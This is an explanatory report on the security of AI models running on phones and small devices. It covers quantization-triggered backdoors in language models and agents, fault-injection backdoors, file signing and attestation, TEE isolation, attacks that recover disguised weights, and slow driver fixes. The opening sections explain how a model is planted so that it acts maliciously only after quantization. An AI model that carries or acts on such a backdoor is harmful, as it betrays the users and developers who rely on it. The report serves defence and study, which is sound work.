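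*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated an early attack of this kind on an image classifier. The trigger worked in 14.8% of cases at 32 bits and in more than 90% at 8 bits. Language models can hide more damaging behaviour. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked GGUF, a family of formats people use to run language models on their own computers. GGUF's rounding is more complicated than the rule above, but this did not prevent the attack. Across three models and nine formats, the altered models were much more harmful after quantization, with a difference of 88.7 percentage points for insecure code and 85.0 for content chosen by the attacker.

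A person might still notice bad code before running it, but an agent's output is a command that other software carries out. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) applied the attack to agents, altering open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, sizes that suit a phone or laptop. At full precision, the models never performed the malicious action on the test inputs that contained the trigger. After quantization, they performed it on 76% to 100% of those inputs, depending on the model and task. Those figures are for whichever of three formats worked best for the attacker in each case, so another format might have been safer.

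These attackers publish a model and wait for somebody to use it, without ever touching the device. This puts an app developer who adapts a public model at more risk than a company that trains its own. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes insiders, who know how the developer will quantize the model, from outsiders, who have to guess.

Developers can remove much of the risk by testing the quantized model in the runtime that will ship. These tests should expose a model that writes insecure code in response to ordinary requests, but they will probably miss a backdoor with a secret trigger, as tests of any model do. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes using the full-precision model, which behaves well, as a reference for repairing the internal differences that quantization introduces. The developer can do this without knowing the trigger, but a phone's owner usually can't,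 because they have only the quantized file.

An attacker may also leave the public model unaltered and tamper with another part of the process. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites attacks on the quantization tool itself, including one that changes which way it rounds. The study's own attack uses a disguised adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies a larger model, so a check of the larger model's file would find nothing wrong.

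### What a flipped bit does

An attacker who can disturb memory may be able to change only a single bit. The damage depends on how the device stores its numbers. For example, a device that stores weights as signed 8-bit integers with a scale of 0.02 stores a weight of 0.5 as 25, or 00011001 in binary. Flipping the bit worth 64 turns 25 into 89 and the weight into 1.78, while flipping the lowest bit changes the weight only to 0.48. Flipping the highest bit, which is worth −128, causes the largest possible change, 2.56, and turns the weight into −2.06.

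A 32-bit floating-point number has no such limit. It consists of a sign bit, an 8-bit exponent and a 23-bit fraction. The exponent is stored with 127 added, so the weight 0.5, or 2⁻¹, is stored with an exponent field of 126, which is 01111110 in binary. If the top bit of that field flips, the field becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The output of any neuron that uses this weight will be far larger than the others in its layer. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which 8-bit integers withstood single faults better than floating-point numbers. Quantization therefore gives phone models some accidental protection. But the scale s is often a floating-point number, and a flip there would change every weight that uses it.

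An attacker can sometimes use software to flip bits in memory without physical access to the device. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. GPUHammer, a 2025 attack on an Nvidia graphics card used in servers, flipped one exponent bit in a 16-bit weight and reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. Such a flip can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. The attacker's program ran on the same card as the victim's model. Memory with error correction can repair a single flipped bit, though it reduces speed and capacity somewhat. Phones use other kinds of memory, so GPUHammer is only indirect evidence about them. Bits can also flip by accident, through radiation or a defective chip.

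### A backdoor triggered by an electromagnetic pulse

An attacker with physical access can use fault injection, deliberately disturbing a chip so that it computes wrongly. This alone usually gives the attacker little control over the result. Hommes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 21% of electromagnetic pulses made an Intel NPU on a USB stick misclassify its input, but the attackers could not choose which wrong answer it gave. Hommes and colleagues gained that control by first planting a backdoor in the model. The backdoor activates only when a fault produces a particular value inside the network.

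The researchers tested the attack on a development board with an Arm Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller, running small 8-bit classifiers for handwritten digits and everyday objects. A probe just above the chip sent a short pulse while the chip was copying the picture or computing a chosen layer. The pulse changed a single byte, in most tests to 127, the highest value it can hold. The researchers had planted weights in the model that force the attacker's answer when this value appears and otherwise have almost no effect. They did this either by poisoning the training data or by editing the finished model. The edited digit model still classified 97.4% of digits correctly, compared with 99.4% for the retrained one.

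The pulse caused the right fault in 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts, depending on the target. Whenever it did, the backdoor worked. Failed attempts were only a minor obstacle for the attacker. When the researchers aimed at a single instruction, 13% of attempts succeeded, and the first success took a median of six tries. On a different board with the same type of processor, brief disturbances of the supply voltage caused the right fault in 32.2% to 100% of attempts.

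Four standard backdoor detectors mostly missed backdoors triggered deep in the network. In the digit model, all four found a backdoor triggered by an input pixel, but only one found the backdoor triggered in the second layer. None found the equivalent backdoor in the object classifier. Most such detectors search for suspicious patterns in the input, but this attack never changes the input.

The attack needs someone who can alter the model before it ships and someone standing next to the device with laboratory equipment. It also needs precise timing. In the experiments, the board signalled when the target operation began, but a real attacker would have to work this out from a side channel. A phone's chip is faster and harder to reach, so simple devices in public places, such as door locks and alarms, are more plausible targets.

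The researchers also tested a defence for the step that copies the input. The chip loads each byte twice, hides each copy with a different random number, and compares the results. The defence detected a fault in 21.4% of 500 pulses, and no attack succeeded. Two faults that produced the same wrong value could still get past it, and the other steps would need their own protection.

### What each check catches

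Most checks on a model file rely on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from every bit of the file. Changing even one bit changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. To sign a model, the developer processes its hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file is the one the developer signed.

Phones check an app's signature when they install it. An attacker who adds a branch to the model inside the package has to sign the altered app with a different key. The phone will reject it as an update to the genuine app, but an Android user can still install it as a new app from a website. The signature also doesn't cover models that the app downloads later, so the developer has to sign those separately.

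Checking a model's hash when it loads catches changes made in storage since installation. Agyemang and Asante observed no such check on Apple's models, and say one would have caught all their edits with little overhead. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, which adds such a check to Android apps. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's start-up. Because the check is part of the app, an attacker who can alter the app can remove it. A check by the operating system would be harder to avoid. A simple hash comparison also can't tell tampering from personalization in models that learn on the device, because their weights are supposed to change. Apple ships three models that can be personalized this way.

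Verified boot checks the operating system each time the device starts. Apple keeps many of its models on a sealed, read-only volume that this check covers. On an ordinary iPhone, even an attacker with root access can't write to that volume. On their jailbroken virtual phone, Agyemang and Asante made the volume writable with one command, but a restart restored the original models. An attacker who controls the start-up process could make the change survive a restart. The seal also doesn't cover models that Apple delivers separately from the operating system, or those inside apps.

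Attestation lets another party check the device remotely. A key built into the hardware signs hashes of the running software along with a new random number from the server, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. A bank could use this to refuse logins from a phone whose face recognition model has changed, provided that the report includes the model. The report describes the device only at the moment of measurement, so it won't reveal a bit that flips in memory a minute later or a fault caused by a pulse during the computation.

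None of these checks shows that everyone received the same model. Someone who stole the developer's key or pressured the developer could get a special version signed for one victim. A public transparency log makes this harder to hide. The developer can add file hashes to the log, but nobody can remove them unnoticed. If devices refuse any file whose hash isn't in the log, the special version's hash has to appear there too, where outsiders may notice it. Google keeps such a log for the system software of its Pixel phones, and Apple keeps one for its Private Cloud Compute servers. A log alone doesn't prevent rollback to an older version with known flaws, because that version's hash is also in the log.

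A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show how the model behaves, so a developer may unknowingly sign a public model that contains a backdoor. The same file can also behave differently depending on the number format used to run it. Liu and Yan loaded the same 9-billion-parameter file, with an identical hash, on two servers. The model behaved normally on the server using 16-bit numbers but performed the malicious action in every test on the server using a 4-bit format. Developers can prevent this difference by signing the quantized file they tested together with the settings for running it. Their tests would still cover only a sample of inputs, and the trigger could be any phrase or sticker the attacker chose.

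## Can isolated hardware protect the model and the user's data?

Isolated hardware can protect both the model and the user's data, even from an attacker who controls the phone's operating system, but few products use it for AI yet. Researchers have run whole language models inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), with the first word of an answer taking 5% to 28% longer to appear. Less demanding designs send disguised weights to an ordinary accelerator, but other researchers have broken most of the well-known ones. In October 2026, Google began isolating the personal data that Android assistants rely on, but the models that process the data still run outside the protected area.

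### Two ways to isolate part of a phone

TrustZone, from the chip designer Arm, is the usual TEE on phones. It gives the CPU two states, ordinary and secure. Android and its apps run in the ordinary state. The secure state runs a separate, much smaller operating system and a few trusted programs, such as the one that checks fingerprints. Software can cross from one state to the other only by calling a monitor, a small program with more privileges than either operating system.

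A hardware filter applies the same division to memory. According to *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), it protects eight regions, each an unbroken stretch of physical memory, and rejects any access from the ordinary state. It also checks direct memory access (DMA), so only devices marked as secure can reach those regions. A second filter stops ordinary software from accessing the controls of secure devices. An attacker with root access to Android therefore can't read the TEE's memory.

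A protected virtual machine achieves much the same with a hypervisor, which is software that runs underneath Android. The hypervisor adds a second page table. The CPU first translates an app's address using the kernel's table, then translates the result using the second table, which only the hypervisor can change. Android's hypervisor, pKVM, removes the protected machine's pages from the table that applies to Android, so the Android kernel can start and stop the machine but can't read its memory. The second table covers only the CPU, so the hypervisor also has to control the IOMMU to block DMA to the protected memory.

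Page tables let a virtual machine use memory from anywhere, which is more flexible than TrustZone's unbroken regions. But the second address translation slows down ordinary apps while it is on. Wang, Shi and colleagues measured an average performance loss of 2.0% across everyday tasks, and 9.8% in the worst case.

With both methods, users trust a smaller set of components instead of Android. For TrustZone, these are the chip, the monitor and the secure operating system, which the phone's maker normally chooses. For a protected virtual machine, they are the chip, its firmware, the hypervisor and the software inside the machine. TrustZone doesn't encrypt main memory, so someone with laboratory equipment might read the memory chips directly.

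### Why the NPU is the hard part

A fingerprint checker needs little memory and runs well on a CPU. A language model with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, and ordinary phones have at most 24. If the trusted execution environment (TEE) reserved that much when the phone started, other apps couldn't use that memory while the phone was on.

The TEE usually can't use the NPU either. Phone makers assign the NPU to the ordinary system because the camera and many apps need it. In tests by Wang, Shi and colleagues, a development board took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model on its CPU. The board's NPU was 12.5 times as fast.

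Some phone chips can switch the NPU to secure use, but according to *sNPU*, by Feng, Feng and colleagues, the whole NPU has to switch at once, its complete driver has to move into the TEE, and its internal memory has to be erased each time. The paper puts the performance loss from such coarse methods at 10% to 20%. Skipping the erasure would put data at risk. LeftoverLocals, a flaw that affected Apple, AMD and Qualcomm hardware, let one program read data that another had left in an accelerator's local memory. *sNPU* proposes an NPU that separates secure and ordinary jobs internally. The prototype showed no slowdown and needed less than 1% more hardware, but existing phones would need a new chip.

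Newer processors support much larger protected areas. However, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), these processors have limited availability and the accelerators attached to them are difficult to secure. *Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 ways of extending a TEE to an accelerator. Of these, 43 work with only one type of accelerator and only 12 have public source code. The review concludes that such designs are not yet widely used, mainly because they add a lot of code that users have to trust and are hard to move between chips.

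Developers who want to protect a model on current phones have three main options:

| Design | What stays in the TEE | What an attacker outside can see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model inside | All weights and calculations | An encrypted file, and the size and timing of jobs | Finding memory and switching the NPU |
| Split model | The weights most worth stealing | The other weights | Preparing each model |
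| Disguised weights | The keys that undo the disguise | Every large weight matrix, in disguise | Correcting every result |

### Running the whole model inside

TZ-LLM protects a model from the phone's own user and from a malicious app that has taken over the operating system. The encrypted model file and its key are both kept in ordinary flash storage, but the key is protected by a second key that only the TEE's operating system can use.

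When an app sends a prompt, the TEE requests memory from the ordinary system right next to the region it already holds. It checks the address it receives, since a compromised system could supply a false one. The ordinary system copies the encrypted weights into the new memory. The TEE then blocks outside access to that memory, decrypts the weights and checks that nobody has changed them.

With the 8-billion-parameter model, these steps and the software's start-up would add 11.6 seconds if they all had to finish before the model began. TZ-LLM saves most of this time by overlapping the work. A dense model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system can load later layers while the NPU computes earlier ones. It also restores the software from a saved state instead of starting it from scratch. After the model answers, the TEE returns the memory used by the last layers first and keeps the early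 layers if there is room, so the next answer can start sooner.

Sharing the NPU is harder. The test board's full driver and the parts of Linux it needs total more than 60,000 lines of code. Moving all of that code into the TEE would also bring in its bugs, and restarting the driver at every switch would take 32 milliseconds each time. Wang, Shi and colleagues instead left power control, clock speed and the job queue to the ordinary driver, and wrote a second driver for the TEE, about 1,000 lines long, that only runs secure jobs.

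The secure driver prepares a job's commands, page table and buffers in secure memory, then puts an empty placeholder in the ordinary driver's queue. When the placeholder reaches the front, the ordinary driver calls the secure one. The secure driver blocks ordinary software from the NPU's controls, then waits for any ordinary job to finish before letting the NPU reach secure memory. If it opened the memory earlier, an attacker's unfinished job could copy the weights out through direct memory access (DMA). The secure driver also numbers its jobs so that a compromised system can't repeat or reorder them. When the job ends, it closes the memory again and returns the NPU to the ordinary driver.

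The team tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with an unprotected system that also loaded the model from flash, the protected system produced the first token 5.2% to 28.3% later on average and generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected system that already had the model in memory, the team reports a first-token overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times for short chat prompts. For longer prompts the overhead was only 8.1% to 21.2%, because most of the loading could take place while the NPU was busy.

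These figures come from a development board, though the team examined Qualcomm's open-source NPU driver and concluded that the same split is possible there. The move to mixture-of-experts models is a bigger obstacle, because TZ-LLM can't predict which experts a prompt will need and has to find memory for all of them. Apple's largest on-device model avoids holding all its experts in memory. TZ-LLM also doesn't cover attacks on the memory chips themselves. These attacks take far more skill than copying a file, but the gap matters because the person trying to steal the model may own the phone.

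*ASGARD* instead puts the model and the accelerator inside a protected virtual machine. It works on older Arm chips, can keep the makers' existing software, and adds almost no running time.

### Splitting the model

A developer can save secure memory by protecting only part of a model. TEESlice, one of the designs in the survey by Huang and colleagues, divides the model before training. The developer takes a public model as a backbone and trains small private slices to go with it. Anyone can download the backbone, so an attacker gains little by reading it, and its heavy calculations can run on an ordinary accelerator. The slices run in the TEE, after the developer has removed their less useful weights to make them fit. However, the developer has to build the model this way from the start.

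*TensorShield* (2025) instead protects only the most sensitive tensors (blocks of weights) in a model. It was 5.85 times as fast on average as earlier protected systems and used 58.66% less energy. According to Huang and colleagues, measuring the hardware to decide where each tensor should run takes 23 to 85 minutes.

The speedup is relative to other protected systems, some of them very slow, so protection may still slow the model down. Choosing which weights to protect is also risky, because the choice is based on what current attacks can do with the exposed weights, and a later attack might do more with them.

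### Disguising the weights

The third design sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary accelerator but changes the weights first, so the accelerator never receives the real ones. The TEE then corrects the results.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, 2 and 1, and two neurons. Each neuron's weights form one column of a two-by-two matrix:

| | First column | Second column | Result for inputs 2 and 1 |
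|---|---|---|---|
| Private weights | (3, 4) | (2, −1) | 10 and 3 |
| Scaled by 2 and by 3 | (6, 8) | (6, −3) | 20 and 9 |
| Swapped, as sent to the accelerator | (6, −3) | (6, 8) | 9 and 20 |

The accelerator returns 9 and 20. The TEE swaps them back and divides by 2 and 3, which gives the correct answers, 10 and 3. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the accelerator would do a million multiplications each time it runs, and the TEE only 1,000 divisions. Real systems also mask the inputs before they leave the TEE.

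Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, developed an attack called ArrowMatch that defeats this kind of disguise. Scaling a column changes its length but not its direction, and swapping columns changes neither. Many developers start from a public model and train it further, which barely turns the columns. An attacker can therefore match each disguised column to the public column that points the same way. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between columns a and b:

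cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two columns' lengths. The result is 1 if the columns point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the public columns are (3.1, 3.9) and (1.9, −1.1). The disguised column (6, 8) has a cosine similarity of 0.9996 with the first and 0.12 with the second, so it must belong to the first neuron. The disguised column has length 10 and the first public column has length 4.98, so the attacker multiplies the disguised column by 0.498 and gets (2.99, 3.99), almost exactly the private weights.

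Real models give the attacker an even clearer signal because their columns have hundreds of entries. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured an average distance (1 minus the cosine) of 0.0006 between a private column and its public original, and 0.80 between the private column and the next closest public one. ArrowMatch identified over 98% of the columns, then corrected their lengths by training on a small set of answers from the protected model. Against five published schemes, the stolen models were nearly as accurate as if the developer had used no protection.

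The same team proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds some multiple of a secret column v to every column:

w′ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where wᵢ is a private column, and pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers. If v is (5, 3), p is 2 and q is −2, the column (3, 4) becomes (−4, 2), which points in a very different direction. For inputs 2 and 1, the accelerator returns −6. The TEE calculates the inputs' product with v, which is 13, and recovers (−6 + 2 × 13)/2 = 10. It needs that product only once for the whole layer, so the work stays small. On a computer with an Intel TEE, the disguise added about 46% to the running time of a similar system that sent its weights undisguised.

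Wang, Dong and colleagues argued that removing ArrowCloak's disguise would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that the argument doesn't prove this. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors, but Wang, Dong and colleagues only rewrote ArrowCloak in a form that resembles the problem.

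Liu and colleagues also broke the scheme in practice. Every disguised column contains some amount of the same v, so an attacker can find v's direction by applying a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to all the columns together. The attacker then removes that direction from both the disguised and the public columns and matches them much as before. This recovered at least 99.92% of the matches without querying the protected model. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs.

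Using more secret columns can make the model harder to rebuild, but correcting the results soon takes the TEE more work than running the layer itself. With 512 secret columns, a rebuilt language classifier agreed with the original only 48% of the time, about what guessing would achieve on its two-way task. For a layer of that model with 768 inputs and 768 neurons, however, the TEE would need about 786,000 multiplications per token to correct the result, compared with 590,000 to compute the whole layer.

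Other schemes share ArrowCloak's weakness. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the leading schemes combine four operations that take little compute: reordering columns, scaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a mask built from a few secret columns. All four leave useful traces of the original directions, and combining them doesn't remove those traces. One attack worked on ArrowCloak and two other schemes from 2025, including LoRO. In *LoRO*, Xiong et al. (2025) had promoted that scheme as taking 1.49 times the normal time, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE.

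A completely random mask would hide the weights, but removing its effect would take the TEE as much computation as the original multiplication. Zhou and colleagues propose two new operations that stop their own attack, but they don't claim that these operations would stop an attack designed to defeat them. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, proposes another scheme that also aims to be fast and secure.

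Given this record, developers should treat disguising weights as a way to delay theft. An attacker can copy the disguised weights now and wait for a better attack, and the developer can't recall the copy. However, these attacks need a public model to compare the weights with, so a company that trains its own model from scratch and never publishes the weights is less exposed.

### Obfuscation and watermarks

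Developers can also obfuscate a model in software alone, by renaming its parts, hiding its weights inside operations or adding layers that do nothing useful. According to Huang and colleagues, a tool called ModelObfuscator does this with only about 1% more delay, but it uses about 20% more memory and adds 3 to 60 megabytes to the app. The obfuscation fails when an attacker observes the model as it runs. A later tool, DynaMO, limited such an attacker to extracting 52.52% of the weights, down from 98.76%, but used 28.1% more memory. An attacker who recovers half of the weights may still have a useful start on reconstructing the model, especially if the rest resemble those of a public model.

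NNSplitter obfuscates a model by altering 0.002% of its weights and keeps the correct values in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Without those values, the model's accuracy falls to 10%. They need very little secure storage, but the phone has to combine them with the rest of the model whenever the model runs.

A watermark can help an owner show that a model was copied, but it doesn't prevent copying. The owner trains or edits the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then tests a suspected copy with them. THEMIS, the tool described earlier, adds such a watermark with some loss of accuracy. A thief can weaken the evidence by converting the model to another format or by having the app alter the model's answers. *Efficient Attestation Framework for Billion-scale On-device LLMs* (2025) instead embeds watermarks in the model's internal values and checks them in the TEE, which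 can show that the device is running the approved model and not a replacement.

### What Google's AISeal protects

AISeal is Google's system for isolating personal data. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) described it in May as part of Android 17, and Google published the design in October. Google wants assistants to draw on an index that connects a person's emails, messages and appointments. The index would also be useful to an attacker, because it gathers in one place data that would otherwise be spread over many apps.

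AISeal keeps databases of this kind in a protected virtual machine on pKVM. Ang and Jiang name AppSearch, an existing Android search tool, as the first database to use it, and phone makers can add their own. Several services share one virtual machine to save memory and battery. The hypervisor separates the group from Android but doesn't separate the services from one another, so the controls between them are important.

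Google has not yet moved the models into the virtual machine. Ang and Jiang say that inference will come through "future integrations with AICore", the Android service that runs Google's local models for apps. According to elbalad.news' *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق*, Google is also still working on giving the virtual machine direct access to the AI accelerator, and has set no date for either change. Without that access, a large model in the virtual machine would have to run on the CPU.

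For now, personal data therefore has to leave the virtual machine before a model can use it. An attacker who controls Android could read whatever the assistant is working on, and could still look for the original emails in the email app. AISeal currently helps by preventing the attacker from simply copying the whole index.

Google has not said which phones have AISeal. MediaTek supports it in the Dimensity 9600 Pro, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips are due to support it too. Even on a phone with a supported chip, the phone's maker has to build its assistant to use AISeal.

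Apple's closest equivalent on the phone is much narrower. Face ID relies on the Secure Enclave, a separate processor with its own operating system and encrypted memory. Since the A14 chip (2020), the Neural Engine has had a secure mode for Face ID, and a hardware controller resets the engine when it switches between the Secure Enclave and ordinary tasks. Apple's general models don't appear to have similar protection. Agyemang and Asante found these models' weights readable in system files, and the operating system, not a TEE, keeps apps away from the language model. Apple's isolated environment for large language models is on its servers, in Private Cloud Compute.

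### The developer's secret and the user's secret

The developer wants to hide the model from the phone's owner. The owner wants to hide photos and messages from everyone else, which may include the developer. A design can do one without the other:

| Design | Hides the model from the owner | Hides the user's data from a compromised operating system |
|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Yes | No, because an ordinary app sends the prompt and receives the answer |
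| AISeal today | No | Only the stored databases |
| AISeal as planned | Possibly, if the model file is also encrypted | Yes, except for the answer that leaves the virtual machine |
| Watermark | No, but it may help prove theft | No |

In the skin app, TZ-LLM's approach would keep a competitor from copying the model, but malware that controlled the phone could still take the photo before it reached the TEE. To protect both the photo and the diagnosis, the camera would have to send the photo straight to the TEE, and the TEE would have to display the diagnosis itself.

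Protecting the developer can add to the user's risk. The TEE may already hold fingerprint data and payment keys, and adding a large program to run language models there introduces a new source of bugs. Feng and colleagues warn that NPUs on phones often have access to secure memory, so a malicious NPU job could steal data such as facial features. TZ-LLM limits this danger by letting the NPU reach only the memory regions its jobs need and by running the small driver without special privileges. Moving the whole driver into the TEE would put users' data at much greater risk.

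Hiding the model can also help users. If Google had kept SafetyCore's nudity filter in a TEE, researchers could not have copied the model file and used it to calculate the altered pictures that fooled the filter. But outsiders would also have found it harder to check what the filter does with private photos.

### When the secure area itself fails

All of these guarantees depend on the TEE's own hardware and software. TechRadar's *'Smartphones were never designed to be vaults'* describes a flaw, CVE-2025-20435, in phones that combine MediaTek processors with Trustonic's TEE, as about a quarter of Android phones do. Donjon, the security research team at crypto wallet maker Ledger, connected a switched-off Nothing CMF Phone 1 to a computer by USB and extracted its root cryptographic keys before Android had started. In under a minute, the team recovered the PIN, decrypted the phone's storage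 and took the secret phrases that control several crypto wallets.

A phone normally limits how often someone can guess the PIN, but an attacker who has the root keys can make the guesses on another computer without that limit. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities. Android wasn't running during the attack, so Donjon didn't have to defeat its protections.

MediaTek sent phone makers a fix on 5 January 2026, and the flaw became public on 2 March. An attacker needs the phone and a cable, so the attack mainly endangers people whose phones are lost, stolen or seized, though TechRadar calls it a zero-click attack.

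A similar flaw could expose a protected model. In TZ-LLM, a hardware key protects the key that encrypts the model file, so an attacker who extracted the hardware key could decrypt the weights on another computer without reading the TEE's memory. The attacker could buy any vulnerable phone that contains the model, whereas stealing someone's messages this way requires getting hold of that person's phone.

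## How are models and drivers updated, and how long do fixes take?

A company that runs its model on a server can replace it for everyone within minutes. On a device, the model, runtime, driver, firmware and boot code come from different companies and change at different speeds. Google can replace the language model on an Android phone in the background, but recent fixes for video drivers and an audio decoder took between two and seven months to reach phones. The first code a chip runs at startup can never change, so a flaw there lasts as long as the device.

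These are rough speeds for a phone that still receives updates:

| Part | Who ships it | How soon a new version can arrive |
|---|---|---|
| An app's own model | The app's developer, usually through an app store | Days |
| The system's language model | Google, in the background; Apple, with the operating system | Days on Android; with the next system version on Apple devices |
| Runtime | Google or Apple, or a developer who includes a copy in the app | Days to weeks |
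| Driver | The chip maker writes it, and the phone maker puts it in a system update | Usually months |
| NPU firmware | The same companies, usually in the same update | Usually months |
| Boot code in read-only memory | The chip maker, at the factory | Never |

The skin app's developer controls the first row and perhaps the third, so a newly released melanoma model may run on a driver that is months old.

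### Which parts bypass manufacturers and carriers

A fix for an Android driver normally passes through several companies. The chip maker sends it to the phone maker, which adds it to its own version of Android, tests the result and often waits for mobile carriers to approve it. Project Zero notes that some phone makers deliver security updates late or not at all.

Google has gradually moved parts of Android out of this queue. Since Android 10, a system called Mainline has packaged some of them as modules that Google can update through Google Play. The Android Open Source Project's list of modules includes Android's own media decoders, AppSearch and the runtime for the retired NNAPI interface. A phone installs either all the modules in a set or none of them, and can roll back the whole set together. Mainline doesn't update the chip maker's software, so a new NPU driver still has to wait for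 a system update.

Fixes for Dolby's decoder also have to wait, because phone makers add it to Android themselves. Google could not repair it through Google Play, the way it could have repaired one of Android's own decoders. Project Zero says that making this possible would require significant changes to how Dolby licenses and ships the decoder.

Google also distributes AICore, the service that runs Gemini Nano for apps, and SafetyCore, which contains the nudity filter. 9to5Google lists both among the "Google System" components in Google's monthly release notes. So if Google built a filter that resists the altered pictures described earlier, it could send it out without asking any phone maker.

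Fix times for runtimes fall between those for models and drivers. Google offers a shared copy of LiteRT through Google Play services and sends out fixes in phases, without any work by app developers. That copy runs models on the CPU and GPU but doesn't yet support NPUs. An app that needs the NPU has to use the standalone version, so a bug in that version stays in the app until its developer releases an update. Google's *LiteRT* describes how Google Play can deliver a suitable NPU runtime together with the model, which saves developers from packaging one for every chip.

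### How a new model reaches the phone

An Android developer can put a model in an "AI pack", a part of the app that contains no code. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* explains that the pack updates with the app, and that the developer can send different models to phones with different chips or amounts of memory. A pack can be up to 1.5 gigabytes. Google Play downloads only the differences between versions, which makes the download much smaller when the developer has changed the app's code but not its model. It probably helps much less after retraining, which tends to change weights throughout the file.

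Large models can also arrive later than the app. If a separate download exceeds 200 megabytes and the phone isn't on Wi-Fi, the download waits until the user agrees to use mobile data. An app therefore has to handle a missing model, for instance by telling the user that the skin check isn't ready yet.

AICore downloads a new version of the system model in the background and keeps the old one for up to three days. Google's *About Android AICore* says this lets the phone return to the old model instantly if the new one encounters an error, without downloading gigabytes again. Keeping both versions is also why AICore's storage use sometimes rises suddenly.

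Apple changes its model through operating system releases, so developers can tell from the system version which model their app is using. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists two changes in 2026, one with iOS 26.4 and one with iOS 27.

### What happens to apps when the base model changes

Suppose the skin app uses Apple's language model to turn its scores into a sentence the user can understand. The developer has written a prompt and checked that the model never describes a suspicious mole as harmless. When the user installs iOS 27, the same prompt goes to a different model. The new model may follow instructions better on average but handle this prompt worse.

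Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to test their prompts on both the old and new models and, if necessary, keep a separate prompt for each. It also advises them to record the old model's answers during the beta programme, the only time Apple includes that model. Developers who miss this period have nothing to compare the new answers with. They can change prompts written into the app only by releasing a new version. If the app fetches prompts from a server, developers can try a new one on a few users first and withdraw it if it fails. The app can store the latest prompt for offline use.

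Adapters, which add extra weights to the base model for a particular task, are more fragile than prompts. Apple's adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which a layer computes

y = Wx + BAx

where x is the layer's input, W is the matrix of the base model's weights, and B and A are two thin matrices that the developer trains. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they have only 32,000 between them.

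The adapter's trained product BA corrects the weights W of one particular base model. If the right weight for a task is 0.7 and the base model has 0.5, training sets the adapter to add 0.2. If the next base model already has 0.7, the old adapter raises it to 0.9. Such errors across many layers can make the output useless, so Apple's software reports an error if an app has no adapter for the exact base model on the phone.

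According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each adapter took up about 160 megabytes, and a developer needed 5,000 or more examples to teach the model a complex task. Developers had to retrain and retest their adapters for each new base model until Apple dropped support for adapters with iOS 27, as a reply in the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms. In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple support engineer directed developers to Core AI, a newer framework.

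Developers who relied on an adapter can try to get the same behaviour from a prompt, or they can supply their own model. A 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight takes 1.5 gigabytes, about nine times as much as the adapter. But it changes only when the developer changes it, which may be worth the space for an app that gives medical advice.

### How long fixes have taken

Project Zero's published dates make it possible to measure several delays:

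| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolby decoder, first Android phones (Samsung) | 26 June 2025 | 12 November 2025 | 139 |
| Dolby decoder, Pixel | 26 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 193 |
| BigWave video driver, Pixel 9 | 20 June 2025 | 6 January 2026 | 200 |
| Video driver, Pixel 10 | 24 November 2025 | February 2026 | 71 |

Dolby and Google share responsibility for the 193 days. The Pixel team told Project Zero that it received Dolby's repaired decoder on 8 October, 104 days after the report. The team then took 89 days to ship it. Google's ChromeOS had started to receive fixes on 18 September, almost three weeks before the Pixel team did.

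Project Zero published the Dolby flaw on 15 October, in line with its usual deadline. Attackers could read about it for 28 days before Samsung's fix and 82 days before Google's. The BigWave flaw was public for 109 days before it was fixed. Publishing before a fix exposed users to some risk, but deadlines give vendors more reason to hurry, and capable attackers may find a flaw on their own.

Dolby's description of the flaw may have slowed the fixes. Its advisory referred to an increased risk if someone used the bug alongside other Pixel vulnerabilities, although Project Zero had told Dolby that the bug was highly exploitable. A phone maker relying on the advisory could reasonably have given the fix low priority.

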